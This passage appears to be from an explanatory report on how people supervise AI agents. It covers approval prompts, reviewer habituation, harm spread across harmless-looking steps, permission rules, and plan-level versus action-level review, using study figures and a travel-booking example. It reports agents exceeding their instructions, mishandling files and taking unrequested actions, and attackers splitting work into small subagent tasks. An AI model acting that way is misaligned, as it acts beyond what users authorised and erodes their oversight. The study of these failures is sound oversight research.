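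The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%. In those missed cases, it had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

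Other evidence suggests that people pay less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, although better code could explain some of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved all actions in advance.

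Even an attentive reviewer can miss harm that builds up over steps that each look harmless, such as the small tasks the 2025 attackers gave Claude's subagents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
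|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the statement.

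People blocked fewer overreaching actions when they set rules in advance than when they judged actions individually. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request. People who judged every action blocked 60% of the seven. In a second group, a model let the clearly acceptable actions through and left ten for the user. This group blocked 54%, so fewer interruptions did not make them more careful. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked 40%.

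People chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For example, 19 of 31 agreed to a $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 11 of 34 people who judged every action. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

### Approving the plan or the action

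No study has yet directly compared approving a plan with approving each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual actions, so they seem to read plans more carefully. But users may also reject a plan because they want something else, and the figures do not show that people catch more dangerous steps by reviewing plans.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants used an older agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Editing could repair a flawed plan, but it made some good plans worse, and participants tended to trust bad plans that looked plausible. Of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result, about half of them because of wrong details in the tool calls. Participants' involvement in the execution helped most when the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary, raising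 the success rate from about 5% to 23%.

The form of the plan may also matter. *Waypoint* (2026) finds that developers have trouble locating a wrong assumption in a plan written as chat text. When 16 developers used a structured plan they could edit and challenge part by part, they more often addressed how the software should behave and how to verify it, though this does not necessarily mean they caught more errors.

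Reviewing at chosen points during the work is a compromise between frequent interruptions and late discovery of errors. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when a check would save more time than it took, weighing the interruption against the work that an undetected error would spoil. Compared with checking only at the end, these checks cut the time needed by 13.5%, and 39 of 48 participants preferred them. The calculation assumes that people can redo a faulty step, so an action that is hard to undo needs a check before it runs, regardless of the calculated timing.

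For the trip, the traveller needs to approve the purchase as well as the plan. The agent writes its first plan before it has searched, so the traveller can approve the limit and the order of the steps but not a price. Just before changing the first booking, the agent can ask again and show both purchases and their total. Software can enforce the rest without asking the traveller. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggests that such requests need not be frequent. With approvals tied to the exact effect of an action, an agent completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task, although simulated reviewers answered them.
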